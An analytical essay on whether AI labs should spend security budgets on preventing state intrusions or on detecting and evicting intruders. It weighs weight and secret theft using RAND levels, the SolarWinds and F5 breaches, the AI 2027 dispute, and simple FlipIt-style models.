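# Removing intruders or keeping them out: security priorities for AI labs

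## The argument and the background it needs

The head of security at an AI lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) cannot afford to counter every threat. They can spend the next dollar on first-entry prevention, also called perimeter prevention, which makes it harder for an attacker to get into the lab's systems or win over its staff. Or they can spend it on finding intruders sooner and removing them completely, which shortens their stay. There is a case for favouring the second option when the attacker is a leading foreign intelligence service, because such a service may get in whatever the lab does and, if it stays hidden, may copy each new model as it comes out of training.

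### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They cost a great deal to produce and very little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models are now old, and training has become more expensive since, so stealing weights saves a thief even more. The thief also escapes the lab's controls, since nobody monitors what they ask the model to do and they can train it to stop refusing requests.

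Algorithmic secrets are the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on model weights to these secrets. It expresses their value in terms of computing power, reporting that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Weights take up terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, whereas secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of the best secrets are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

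A stolen weight file gives the thief one model they can use at once, while a stolen training method can improve several generations of the thief's own models if they have the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Some methods become outdated in weeks and others stay valuable for years. So removing an intruder stops them from stealing new weights, but they keep any training method they have already learned.

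### One intrusion, stage by stage

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, describes a fairly ordinary attack in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). The attacker gets an employee to open a message or visit a website, and runs code on that employee's computer. From there the attacker moves to the company's servers, finds the weights, copies them and sends them out. Different defences act at different stages of the attack.

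| Stage | What the attacker does | Defences that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Exploits a software flaw, steals a password, recruits an employee or tampers with a supplier's product | First-entry prevention: prompt updates, strong authentication, vetting of staff and suppliers |
| Foothold | Secures access to systems or staff that they can use again | Detection, and eviction, which means removing every foothold the attacker holds |
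| Spread | Moves from machine to machine and collects permissions | Inner barriers, such as separate networks and short lists of people with access; detection |
| Theft | Copies weights or secrets and gets them out | Inner barriers, such as caps on how fast data can leave |
| Continued access | Stays quiet and waits for the next model | Detection and eviction; clean rebuilds, which replace systems with new ones from sources the lab believes to be uncompromised; insider rotation, which moves people out of sensitive posts on a schedule |

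The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, went through all of this. Nevo tells Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers, by most estimates a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a backdoor in a software company's updates, which 18,000 organisations installed. The attackers then chose more than 200 of these organisations for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The malware waited about two weeks before contacting the attackers, who used it to copy emails, documents and certificates and to spread further. Nevo cites estimates that they had about 14 months before anyone noticed.

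Two lengths of time matter in a case like this. Dwell time is how long an attacker is inside before being discovered. Time to theft is how long the attacker takes, after entry, to find the weights and copy them out. If time to theft is a few weeks, a lab that cuts dwell time from 14 months to three months still loses the model it had when the intruder arrived, though it may save later models.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

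RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse its scale. The figures are rough equivalents for a single operation. Each security level describes a system that can stop the same-numbered class of attacker.

| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
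| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| 3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but much more access | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops them |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most |
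| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: one could plausibly claim that it stops most |

The promise is noticeably weaker in the bottom row. The jump from class 4 to class 5 is also big. The most capable states can run more than 100 class 4 operations a year but only a handful of class 5 ones, which can draw on expertise years ahead of anything public. "Top-tier state attacker" here means class 5, a leading intelligence service that has decided this particular lab is worth the effort.

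The budgets probably overstate what attacks cost. A state that has already built its tools and infrastructure can reuse them, as RAND points out, so one more operation costs much less than developing one from scratch. This matters for eviction too, because an intelligence service that loses one foothold may not have to spend much to try for another.

Most labs have not promised anything close to level 5. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to level 3, and others have made no public security commitment.

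### The public record on stolen weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, but they did find other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. Two models had leaked earlier, Meta's Llama in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024, but neither leak looks like espionage. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked, and that Mistral's chief executive blamed the Miqu leak on an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer.

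In a more recent case, the US Justice Department said on October 13, 2026, that federal agents had arrested a man who was then an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with the company say staff had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. The charge does not involve stolen model weights, though conversations can contain algorithmic secrets.

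The lack of confirmed thefts of model weights offers little comfort, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States may have tried and failed to steal weights, or they may have succeeded quietly, and outsiders can't currently tell which. Any argument about intruders in AI labs therefore relies on cases from other industries and on expert judgement.

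### The argument in five steps

1. Top-tier state attackers will gain a foothold in a lab they care enough about.
2. That foothold will outlast a model generation, so the attacker will still be inside when the lab finishes its next model.
3. The lab's loss therefore grows with the length of the stay.
4. A lab can shorten the stay more cheaply than it can prevent entry.
5. So the lab should spend on detection, clean rebuilds and insider rotation rather than on making first entry harder.

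This argument combines views that people hold separately. RAND comes close to making the claim about entry and makes part of the claim about persistence, but does not draw the conclusion. The overview of its five benchmarks includes a good deal of detection work, such as decoy systems and regular checks for compromise. It lists neither periodic rebuilding nor scheduled staff rotation, and it keeps adding preventive measures up to the highest benchmark.

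RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible", and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its experts disagreed widely. Some held that the level 3 benchmark was enough against everybody, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Nevo, speaking to Rodriguez and Harris, thinks both views are wrong, because past breaches show that ordinary good practice isn't enough, but countries have also wanted some pieces of information and never got them.

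Attackers can also get in through employees, and Nevo illustrates the risk with a simple calculation. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the lab is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

This evidence doesn't fully support the claim that states will get a foothold, however, because RAND's levels concern whether the attacker obtains the weights, and a lab could fail to keep an intruder out and still protect the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built level 5 facilities intended to do this against the most advanced states, with strictly partitioned systems and links that carry data in only one direction. The design only covers running finished models, and an intruder waiting for the next model would be more interested in where the lab trains it.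 The questions here are how well barriers hold up in both settings and how much harder a lab can make entry.

The evidence that intruders stay for a long time is weaker than it first appears. RAND states that most advanced persistent threats (well-resourced attackers who settle into a network and try not to be caught) "persist for years before discovery". But its footnote cites a 2017 study of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. How long a flaw stays secret doesn't show how long an intruder goes undetected. SolarWinds is better evidence, and 14 months of access could cover more than one new model if a lab's next model is only months away. However, the SolarWinds attackers kept their access to networks that changed little, while a lab may train its next model on new machines with new credentials. The dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario from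 April 2025, is directly relevant to whether access carries over.

Whether the loss grows with the length of an intruder's stay depends on what the lab is afraid of. If the worry is a rival country keeping pace, a steady supply of new models is much worse than one model that soon falls behind. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that he is most concerned about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, and in that case it hardly matters that the lab has a better one a few months later. One theft of a sufficiently dangerous model does most of the damage, and evicting the intruder the following week doesn't help much. The arithmetic of entry, length of stay and time to theft shows how much a shorter stay reduces the number of stolen models, but it doesn't measure how bad each theft is.

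The claim about cost has the least evidence behind it. RAND found more agreement among its experts on which measures belong at each level than on which ones contribute most to security, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately do not rank measures within a level. Comparing detection with prevention dollar for dollar would require that kind of ranking. The closest substitute is practical experience of how long defenders take to find a careful intruder, how often an evicted attacker comes back, and how much rotation disrupts a research team that depends on a few people's knowledge.

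### How this differs from "assume breach"

"Assume breach," an older maxim among security engineers, means designing a system as though an attacker is already inside, so that one stolen password or one bad employee doesn't expose everything. Engineers who follow it still try to keep attackers out.

RAND gives similar advice for level 3. Defenders at that level must assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they work at the company or know of a flaw that nobody else does. RAND therefore recommends mostly inner barriers: fewer people with access to the weights, software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and independent layers of security, with two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

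The five-step argument also starts from "assume breach", then adds a claim about time and a claim about money. A head of security could fully accept "assume breach" and still spend the next dollar on isolating the weights, hoping that an intruder who stays for years never reaches them. They would prefer detection, rebuilds and rotation only if they also thought that a top-tier state attacker will get past those barriers, and that the access it gains in attacking today's model will still work on the next one.

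## Whether one intrusion gives access to later models

A lab that trains a new model doesn't build a new company around it. The same people log in through the same accounts and work on much of the same code, so an intruder who got in during the last project may well have a way in during the next one. The argument for eviction needs more than this. For the intruder to end up with every later model, three things must be true each time the lab finishes one:

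1. The intruder still has some access to the lab's systems or staff.
2. That access reaches the place where the lab keeps the new weights.
3. The intruder can copy the weights out without anyone noticing.

Going unnoticed helps a thief mainly with stealing later models. A lab that discovers a theft an hour afterwards has still lost that model, but it can look for the thief and tighten its security before it finishes the next one.

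Some made-up numbers show how hard it is for an intruder to get every later model. Suppose each of the three conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The intruder then has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of quietly getting the next model. If the outcome for each model were independent, the chance of getting three in a row would be about 13%. In practice, a weakness that exposed one model will often still be there for the next, so the chance of getting all three would be somewhere between 13% and 51%, well below the 80% chance that the intruder is still inside when the next model is ready.

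### What carries over and what changes

Labs don't publish inventories of what they replace between models. Going by how large software companies usually work, the pattern is probably something like this:

| What the attacker can get at | Does it last until the next model? | Does it lead to the new weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | Usually, because replacing it disrupts everyone | Often, if the same system decides who may read the weights; not if the training cluster checks identity separately |
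| Code repositories | Almost always, since new models build on old code | Not directly, though they contain training methods and clues to how the lab arranges its systems |
| Build tools, which turn code into running programs | Usually | Possibly, because the programs they produce run on the training machines |
| Administrators' accounts | Until the person leaves or the lab resets the account | Yes, if that administrator runs the new cluster or its storage |
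| Suppliers | Often for years | A cloud provider may be very close to the weights, a payroll firm nowhere near them |
| Staff | Mostly | Yes for the few who can read the weights; many more know the methods |
| Computing clusters | Often not, as labs add newer machines | Only if the lab extends the old cluster or connects the new one to it |
| Storage | It may change with the cluster | Only if the lab saves the new weights in the same place |
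| Encryption keys | Labs can change them easily, but may not | An old key shouldn't open new files, but an intruder who controls the system that issues keys can get new ones |
| Network limits | Labs can tighten them quickly | No, but they affect how long copying takes |

An intruder tends to keep access to a lab's code, documents and staff longer than to the machines that hold the weights, because the former change little from year to year and the lab is most likely to replace the latter. Login systems and administrators' accounts are the main exception, because they can last for years and also give access to new machines. If the office and the training cluster share a login system, an intruder who controls it may get into a new cluster on the day it opens. If the cluster has its own login system, the intruder has to break in again from the office network.

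An intruder who is inside while the lab plans its next cluster can read the plans and learn who will run the cluster. So new hardware doesn't restore security by itself, although it gives the lab a convenient time to cut old connections.

Labs could also update one model continuously instead of training a separate model each time. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional US lab called OpenBrain keeps training its model Agent-2 and updates the weights every day. If real labs worked this way, they would have no regular point at which the machines and keys changed. An intruder who had reached the weights once could keep collecting newer versions until the lab deliberately made such a change.

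### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The same scenario led to a direct argument about repeat theft. In the scenario, China's cyber force thinks in mid-2026 that it can steal OpenBrain's weights "perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. So China waits for a better model and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. China does not steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 in the following months, although some officials suggest in August that it try again, perhaps by physically entering a data centre.

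Throughout this time, China still has people inside OpenBrain. They have been there for years, and the last of them keeps sending information to Beijing until August. The scenario therefore shows access persisting, but suggests that it probably doesn't keep leading to the weights.

One reader thought it naive for the story to limit China to one or two thefts. The attacker in the story is determined and well funded, already has insiders who can describe the lab's infrastructure, and knows how the lab developed its models. The reader also mentioned distillation, training one model on another's answers, as a way to gain much of a model's ability without access to its weights.

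One of the authors largely conceded the point. They replied that it was "very plausible" that China would steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and that the choice had been "a toss up". From memory, they gave two main reasons for stopping at one theft:

- OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make a second theft harder, and above all make it take longer to prepare.
- China is only two to three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the higher cost.

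A footnote to the scenario explains the first reason in more technical terms. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and after OpenBrain closes many of its fast internet connections, copying it out would take more than three months. The footnote claims only that US intelligence would see a top-priority state operation coming, not that the delay would stop it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the scenario before its release, disagrees with the outcome. He guesses that China would have stolen the later stages of training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights. He has become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data because models may be smaller than the scenario assumes and get more of their ability from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and because thieves may be able to compress what they take. He still finds a single theft plausible,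 but less likely. He also notes that OpenBrain has only three main models before December 2027, when its security becomes very good, so even two thefts would give China two-thirds of them.

The two sides disagree less than the phrases "one theft" and "every model" suggest. They mostly disagree about whether the lab can tighten its security before the next theft, which depends on someone noticing the last one. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, reports a poll in which ten workshop participants gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month. Dean raised this figure somewhat to fit a story in which the government is paying close attention. At the polled odds, there is a serious possibility of a second theft from a lab that doesn't know about the first.

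These are all judgements about a hypothetical scenario. Dean also reports that 21 of 27 participants in an earlier workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030, but none of the poll questions was about a second theft.

The claim that China would gain little from a second theft is easier to compare with the real world. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. Dean also has China about six months behind until it steals Agent-2, so the current gap resembles the one before the fictional theft and doesn't show what a second theft would be worth.

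Distillation has also become a source of dispute. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven China-based labs of attacks on its models and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports similar accusations from US agencies against six firms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. These claims come from one of the affected companies and the US government.

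If they are right, a rival can get part of the value of each released model without a foothold, so evicting intruders won't stop it. The rival also has less reason to steal those models' weights. Neither point applies to a model that outsiders can't query, such as Agent-2, which OpenBrain keeps for its own research.

### The F5 intrusion

F5 makes networking software that many large organisations use to direct and protect their traffic. In October 2025 it disclosed that a state attacker had spent a long time in the systems where it develops one of its products, which makes the case a useful comparison for an AI lab.

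F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), an investor filing about major events, describes an attacker's "long-term, persistent access" to the development environment for its BIG-IP products and to a platform where its engineers share knowledge. The attacker copied files that included parts of the BIG-IP source code, information about security flaws F5 was still working on, and technical details about a small percentage of customers.

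F5 learned of the intrusion on August 9, 2025, but, as The Stack noted, did not say when it began. People whom F5 had briefed said the attackers entered in late 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2025), which would mean they were inside for a little under two years before F5 found out. They also said the attackers got in through F5 software that the company's staff had left exposed to the internet, against F5's guidelines for customers. F5 declined to comment on this account. Other sources blamed Chinese state-backed hackers, and a Chinese official called the claim groundless.

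After establishing their access, the hackers were reportedly almost inactive for more than a year. One of the people briefed said intruders commonly do this to outlast a company's logs, the activity records that investigators rely on, which many firms delete after about a year. If that account is right, the attackers did very little for more than half their stay. A long intrusion therefore doesn't necessarily mean a steady flow of stolen material, but an intruder who can wait a year could also wait for a lab's next model.

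The attackers' reach was uneven too. F5 found no evidence that they had entered the development environment of NGINX, another of its products. It also found no evidence that they had changed any source code or the systems that build and release its software, and two outside security firms reviewed that finding and agreed. But Schneier, in *Serious F5 Breach*, quotes a report that the hackers controlled the part of the network F5 uses to create and distribute BIG-IP updates. Both accounts can be true, since an attacker may control a system without altering what it produces. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief admits that the company's controls were strong in some places and not in others. He also bases part of his assessment on the available logs, so missing logs could hide some of what happened.

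The case shows that a state attacker can remain in a development environment for a long time and take what engineers keep there. It doesn't show that the attacker could have reached a separately guarded store, or moved terabytes out of it unnoticed. F5 also doesn't say whether the attackers collected each new version of its software as engineers finished it. We can't infer how long such intrusions usually last from a single case that was eventually detected.

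### Why continuing access may matter more for secrets

The F5 attackers took source code and notes on unfinished work, which look more like algorithmic secrets than model weights. Such material is small, many engineers need it, and it goes out of date, so an intruder who wants it has good reason to stay.

Dean's forecast sets separate security levels for weights and secrets. To meet a given level for secrets, a lab must have a 95% chance of keeping that level's class of attacker from taking more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most important kilobytes of the past month's findings. The comparable figure for weights is about 2 terabytes a month. Dean describes the difference as around a millionfold, but the two figures differ by a factor of two billion. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading lab have fairly broad access to these findings and could probably reproduce them from memory.

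This makes all three conditions easier to meet. The chat systems, documents and code repositories that survive from one model to the next hold the secrets, so the intruder doesn't need to break into the new training cluster. A page of notes leaving the network is also much harder to spot than a huge weight file. Some thefts don't involve the network. An OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder in a room that hosted discussions of proprietary research and product plans, according to the criminal complaint described in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

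*AI 2027* follows the same logic. After the theft of Agent-2, US officials believe the weights are safe for now, but China's last remaining spy tells Beijing about the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. In Dean's forecast for August 2027, OpenBrain has reached security level 4 for weights but only level 3 for secrets.

How much a thief gains from stolen secrets depends on its own AI projects and computing power. Russia also steals secrets in the scenario, but it can't do much with them without a major AI project. China can use them, but 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. A country short of chips may prefer to steal finished weights, because the lab has already done the training. But better methods would let it get more out of the chips it has, and it needs continuing access to keep stealing new methods. A lab worried about losing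 its methods therefore benefits from shortening an intruder's stay, even if the intruder never reaches the weights.

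## How entry, length of stay and stolen models are related

A lab can reduce the time attackers spend inside by removing them sooner or by letting them in less often. So although a long stay does more damage than a short one, that alone doesn't mean a lab with persistent intruders should spend on removing them. The small numerical model below compares the two approaches. Its numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has published rates of entry and removal for an AI lab.

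### Time inside

Suppose one attacker is trying to get into a lab. From outside, the attacker gets in at an entry rate of *a* times a year, so the average wait is 1/*a* years. Once inside, the attacker stays for 1/*r* years on average, where *r* is the removal rate. Assume too that the chance of removal doesn't change during the stay, so an intruder who arrived a year ago is no easier to find than one who arrived yesterday. The attacker alternates between waits outside and stays inside, and the long-run share of time inside is

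(1/*r*) ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*r*) = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the attacker takes two years on average to get in and then stays for one, so the lab has an intruder 33% of the time. Halving the entry rate lengthens the average wait to four years, while doubling the removal rate shortens the average stay to six months. Either change alone reduces the time with an intruder to 20%.

Halving *a* always has the same effect as doubling *r*, because only their ratio matters. The fact that intruders persist is therefore not by itself a reason for a lab to prefer removal to prevention.

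### Time to theft

The two stop being equal once we count only the intruders who stay long enough to steal something. Let *t* be the time to theft, in years. The chance that a stay lasts longer than *t* is e^(−*rt*), so the share of time in which an attacker has been inside for longer than *t* is

*a* / (*a* + *r*) × e^(−*rt*)

If the dates when the lab finishes its models are unrelated to when the attacker enters and leaves, this is also the share of new models that an established intruder can take on the day the lab finishes them. The table uses a time to theft of three months (*t* = 0.25). Its last column counts separate thefts, meaning stays long enough for the attacker to steal at least one model.

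| Change | Average stay | Share of time inside | Share of time inside for over three months | Separate thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*a* = 0.5, *r* = 1) | One year | 33% | 26% | 0.26 |
| Halve the entry rate | One year | 20% | 16% | 0.16 |
| Double the removal rate | Six months | 20% | 12% | 0.24 |
| Divide the entry rate by 12 | One year | 4% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Multiply the removal rate by 12 | One month | 4% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

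Doubling the removal rate now beats halving the entry rate, though only by 12% to 16%. The difference is large at the bottom of the table, where removal takes a month and theft takes three. Faster removal helps in two ways: attackers spend less time inside, and fewer of them stay long enough to steal a model. The second effect is tiny when stays are much longer than the time to theft, because almost every intruder has time to steal. If the average stay falls from ten years to five, the share of intruders who last three months falls only from about 98% to 95%. If it falls from a month to two weeks, that share drops from 5% to about 0.2%.

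The last column matters most to a lab that, like Sella Nevo, worries about a single dangerous theft. Doubling the removal rate barely reduces the number of separate thefts. The lab evicts the attacker sooner, but the attacker also starts trying again sooner, and most stays are still long enough to steal a model. Halving the entry rate cuts separate thefts by 40%. Modest improvements in removal therefore do little for such a lab, though they help rather more if a lab fears losing every model.

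Security engineers have an older version of this comparison, which Winn Schwartau gives as P > D + R. The time a protective device holds off an attacker (P) must exceed the time it takes to detect the attack (D) and respond to it (R). In his example, police take about two minutes to reach a jewellery store with no effective protection, so robbers have two minutes to work. The rule treats these times as fixed. When stays vary, 37% of intruders still finish the theft if the average stay equals the time the theft takes. To reduce that share to 5%, the average stay must fall to a third of that time.

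Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, turned the same idea into a game in which the defender checks the system at regular intervals. If the checks are frequent enough, the attacker's share of control is

(half the time between checks + detection time + reaction time) ÷ time between attacks

The time an attack needs to succeed doesn't appear in the formula, so the paper advises such a defender to concentrate on detection and reaction. The formula supports prevention as well as removal, though, because it includes the time between attacks. A lab that makes entry difficult enough for attackers to try half as often also halves their share of control.

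There is very little data on whether theft or discovery comes first in practice. Farhang and Grossklags looked at 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database and found an exact time between entry and theft for only five. Those times ranged from two days to two months. In the four cases that also had an exact time of discovery, the theft came first. These are old cases from a variety of organisations, and someone moving terabytes of weights may need longer.

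### Why the average stay can mislead

In the model, every intruder is equally easy to find, which is probably its least realistic assumption. A lab may never notice a careful intruder, even if it catches clumsy ones within days.

Suppose 98% of intruders stay for a week on average and the other 2% stay for three years. The average stay is just under a month, as in the bottom row of the table. But the share of time in which an intruder has been inside for more than three months is now 2.7% rather than 0.2%, almost all of it because of the rare long stays. The intruders who stay that long are likely to be the top-tier state attackers that the lab is most worried about. So a lab can't conclude from a low average that it removes intruders faster than they steal, especially as measured dwell times leave out undetected intruders.

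### Footholds that nobody removes

In the worst case, the lab never finds the attacker. Over a period of *T* years, the expected share of time with an intruder inside is then

1 − (1 − e^(−*aT*)) / (*aT*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *T* = 5, this comes to 63%. Halving the entry rate reduces it to 43%, so prevention is still useful against an attacker whom the lab can't remove. However, prevention only delays the intrusion. Over 20 years the two figures are 90% and 80%, and both approach 100% over longer periods. Whether two extra years of safety are worth the money depends on how much the lab expects to have at stake in those years.

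The same formula applies to a lab that rebuilds everything on a schedule, whether or not it has found an intruder. *T* is then the time between rebuilds, assuming for now that each rebuild removes every foothold, though real ones may not. With *a* = 0.5, an intruder is inside 21% of the time if the lab rebuilds yearly and 6% if it rebuilds quarterly. As before, halving the entry rate has the same effect as halving the interval, and either change lowers the yearly figure from 21% to about 12%.

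One advantage of scheduled rebuilds over detection is that they limit the longest stay as well as the average. If theft takes at least three months and a perfect rebuild happens every three months, no intruder has enough time. This works only if attackers must start over after each rebuild. An intruder who spent the previous three months learning where the weights are may need only a few days after getting back in.

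### The game FlipIt

The rates so far have been fixed, but a real attacker can respond to what the lab does. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, model this as a game between an attacker and a defender who compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. The rules are short:

- Either player can move at any time. A move costs something and gives that player control.
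- Neither player sees the other's moves. A player finds out who had control only by moving.
- Each player's score is the share of time they had control, minus what they spent on moves.

A lab makes a move by resetting its systems, for example by reinstalling its servers or changing every password, and the attacker makes a move by breaking in. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply the game to resetting passwords, replacing encryption keys and refreshing virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software.

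In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals after a random start. Suppose the lab resets every year and the attacker breaks in every two years. Half the lab's intervals contain a break-in, on average halfway through, so the attacker has control for a quarter of the time. With quarterly resets, that share falls to about 6%. If only the attacker moves at random times, van Dijk and colleagues' formula gives 21% for yearly resets and 6% for quarterly ones, the same as the rebuild model. If both players move at random times, their formula for the attacker's share is *a* / (*a* + *r*).

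In the game, the attacker may also give up. The cost of a break-in, *k*, is expressed as the time the attacker must keep control to earn it back. If the lab resets at intervals shorter than 2*k*, an attacker who doesn't know when the resets happen keeps control for less than half an interval on average. That is less than *k*, so break-ins lose money on average and the attacker's best choice is to stop trying.

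An attacker who can learn the reset times is harder to deter, because they can break in just after each reset and keep control for almost the whole interval. Periodic resets are close to useless against such an attacker unless the lab makes them more often than every *k*. Random intervals work better because the attacker can't use the time of the last reset to predict the next one. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues improved the defender's score by a further 15% to 140% by adding a fixed wait before each random interval.

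Both limits are proportional to *k*, so if a break-in costs the attacker twice as much, the lab can reset half as often and still make attacks unprofitable. Preventing first entry can therefore save the lab money on rebuilding.

This holds for deterrence, but not everywhere in the game. Van Dijk and colleagues also work out the equilibrium, the point at which neither player can do better by changing speed alone. Let *c* be the cost of a reset, measured by how much control time it is worth to the lab. The equilibrium time between resets is 2*k* if a break-in costs more than a reset (*k* > *c*), and 2*c*²/*k* if it costs less. Suppose a reset costs a month of control:

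| Cost of a break-in | Time between resets | Attacker's share of control |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | Four months | 75% |
| One month | Two months | 50% |
| Two months | Four months | 25% |

When break-ins cost the attacker very little, the lab resets infrequently. Making entry harder then leads it to reset more often, because resets become worth their cost. The lab can reset less often only once a break-in costs the attacker more than a reset costs the lab. The attacker's share of control falls steadily as entry gets harder.

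The main lesson van Dijk and colleagues draw is that defenders should lower the cost of their own moves so that they can move often. They see great potential in virtual machines, which a company can replace much more easily than physical ones. But when a break-in costs more than a reset, the attacker's share of control at equilibrium is *c*/(2*k*), where *c* is the cost of a reset and *k* is the cost of a break-in. Halving the cost of a reset therefore halves the attacker's share, and so does doubling the cost of a break-in.

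Regular resets probably can't make a top-tier state attacker give up. Suppose a break-in costs a state $10 million, which is RAND's upper limit for a standard operation, and a year of access is worth $1 billion to it. Then *k* is a hundredth of a year, and the lab would have to reset everything at least every four days against an attacker who learns the schedule. Doubling the cost of entry would lengthen the interval to about a week. Resets at a more realistic pace can still shorten the attacker's stays, but the attacker will keep coming back.

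### Mobile adversaries and renewed secrets

Cryptographers had already studied attackers who move between machines. In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung consider an all-powerful adversary who infects machines in a network at the same rate as the defender detects infected ones. The adversary may infect every machine at some point, but controls only a fixed fraction of them at once. A network that can tolerate this doesn't need any single machine to stay uninfected forever.

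Proactive secret sharing applies the idea to a secret such as an encryption key. Ordinary secret sharing splits the key into pieces, called shares, and stores them in different places, so that a thief needs a minimum number of them to recover the key. But a patient thief can collect them one at a time. In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues therefore replace all the shares periodically without changing the key. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so the thief has to collect enough of them between two renewals.

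Suppose a key is split into five shares, any three of which reveal it, and an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing each share in any quarter. If the shares never change and the thefts are independent, the attacker has about a 23% chance of getting the key within a year. Renewing the shares every quarter lowers the chance to about 3%.

The details of the renewal matter. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007), in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, examined two ways of renewing shares and found that neither was secure against a mobile adversary.

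A lab could protect the keys to its stored weights with a sound scheme that splits each key into shares and renews them, which makes stolen shares useless. But the lab cannot later do anything to stop a thief from using a stolen copy of the weights. The machines that train or run a model also usually need the weights in usable form, so an intruder who controls those machines may not need the key.

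### What the model leaves out

In both the entry-and-removal model and FlipIt, removing an attacker returns the lab to its original state, but a real thief keeps whatever they took. The entry-and-removal model also counts a new AI model as safe if no established intruder is present on the day the lab finishes it, although someone may steal it months later while it is still valuable. Finally, it assumes that any intruder who stays long enough can reach the weights, but a separate training cluster may prevent this.

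An evicted attacker may also find it easier to get back in than to get in the first time. *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) presents a version of FlipIt in which information leaks gradually and the defender can't undo the leak. Each reset removes only part of the attacker's foothold, so the next attempt begins with a head start. In the paper's numerical examples, the defender resets more often as the attacker gets faster, but gives up if the attacker is too fast or resets cost too much.

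Easier re-entry can cancel much of the benefit of faster removal. If an evicted attacker gets back in after six months on average, rather than two years, the 26% in the first table becomes 52%. Doubling the removal rate lowers it to 30%, which is still worse than the 26% for slow removal with hard re-entry. Help from an employee could have a similar effect, since inside information can reduce the cost of an attack (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2016, *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*). Closing the route an attacker used is therefore part of removal, even though it looks like prevention.

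Several attackers may also be inside at once. If three states act independently and each has a 26% chance of being established when the lab finishes a model, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them is. Halving the rate at which each state gets in reduces this to 40%, and doubling the rate at which each is removed reduces it to 32%. A full rebuild may be especially useful here because it can remove intruders the lab doesn't know about, whereas an investigation that finds one may miss the other two. Labs also have more than one thing to defend, which the basic game leaves out. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several resources.

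### Where the next dollar should go

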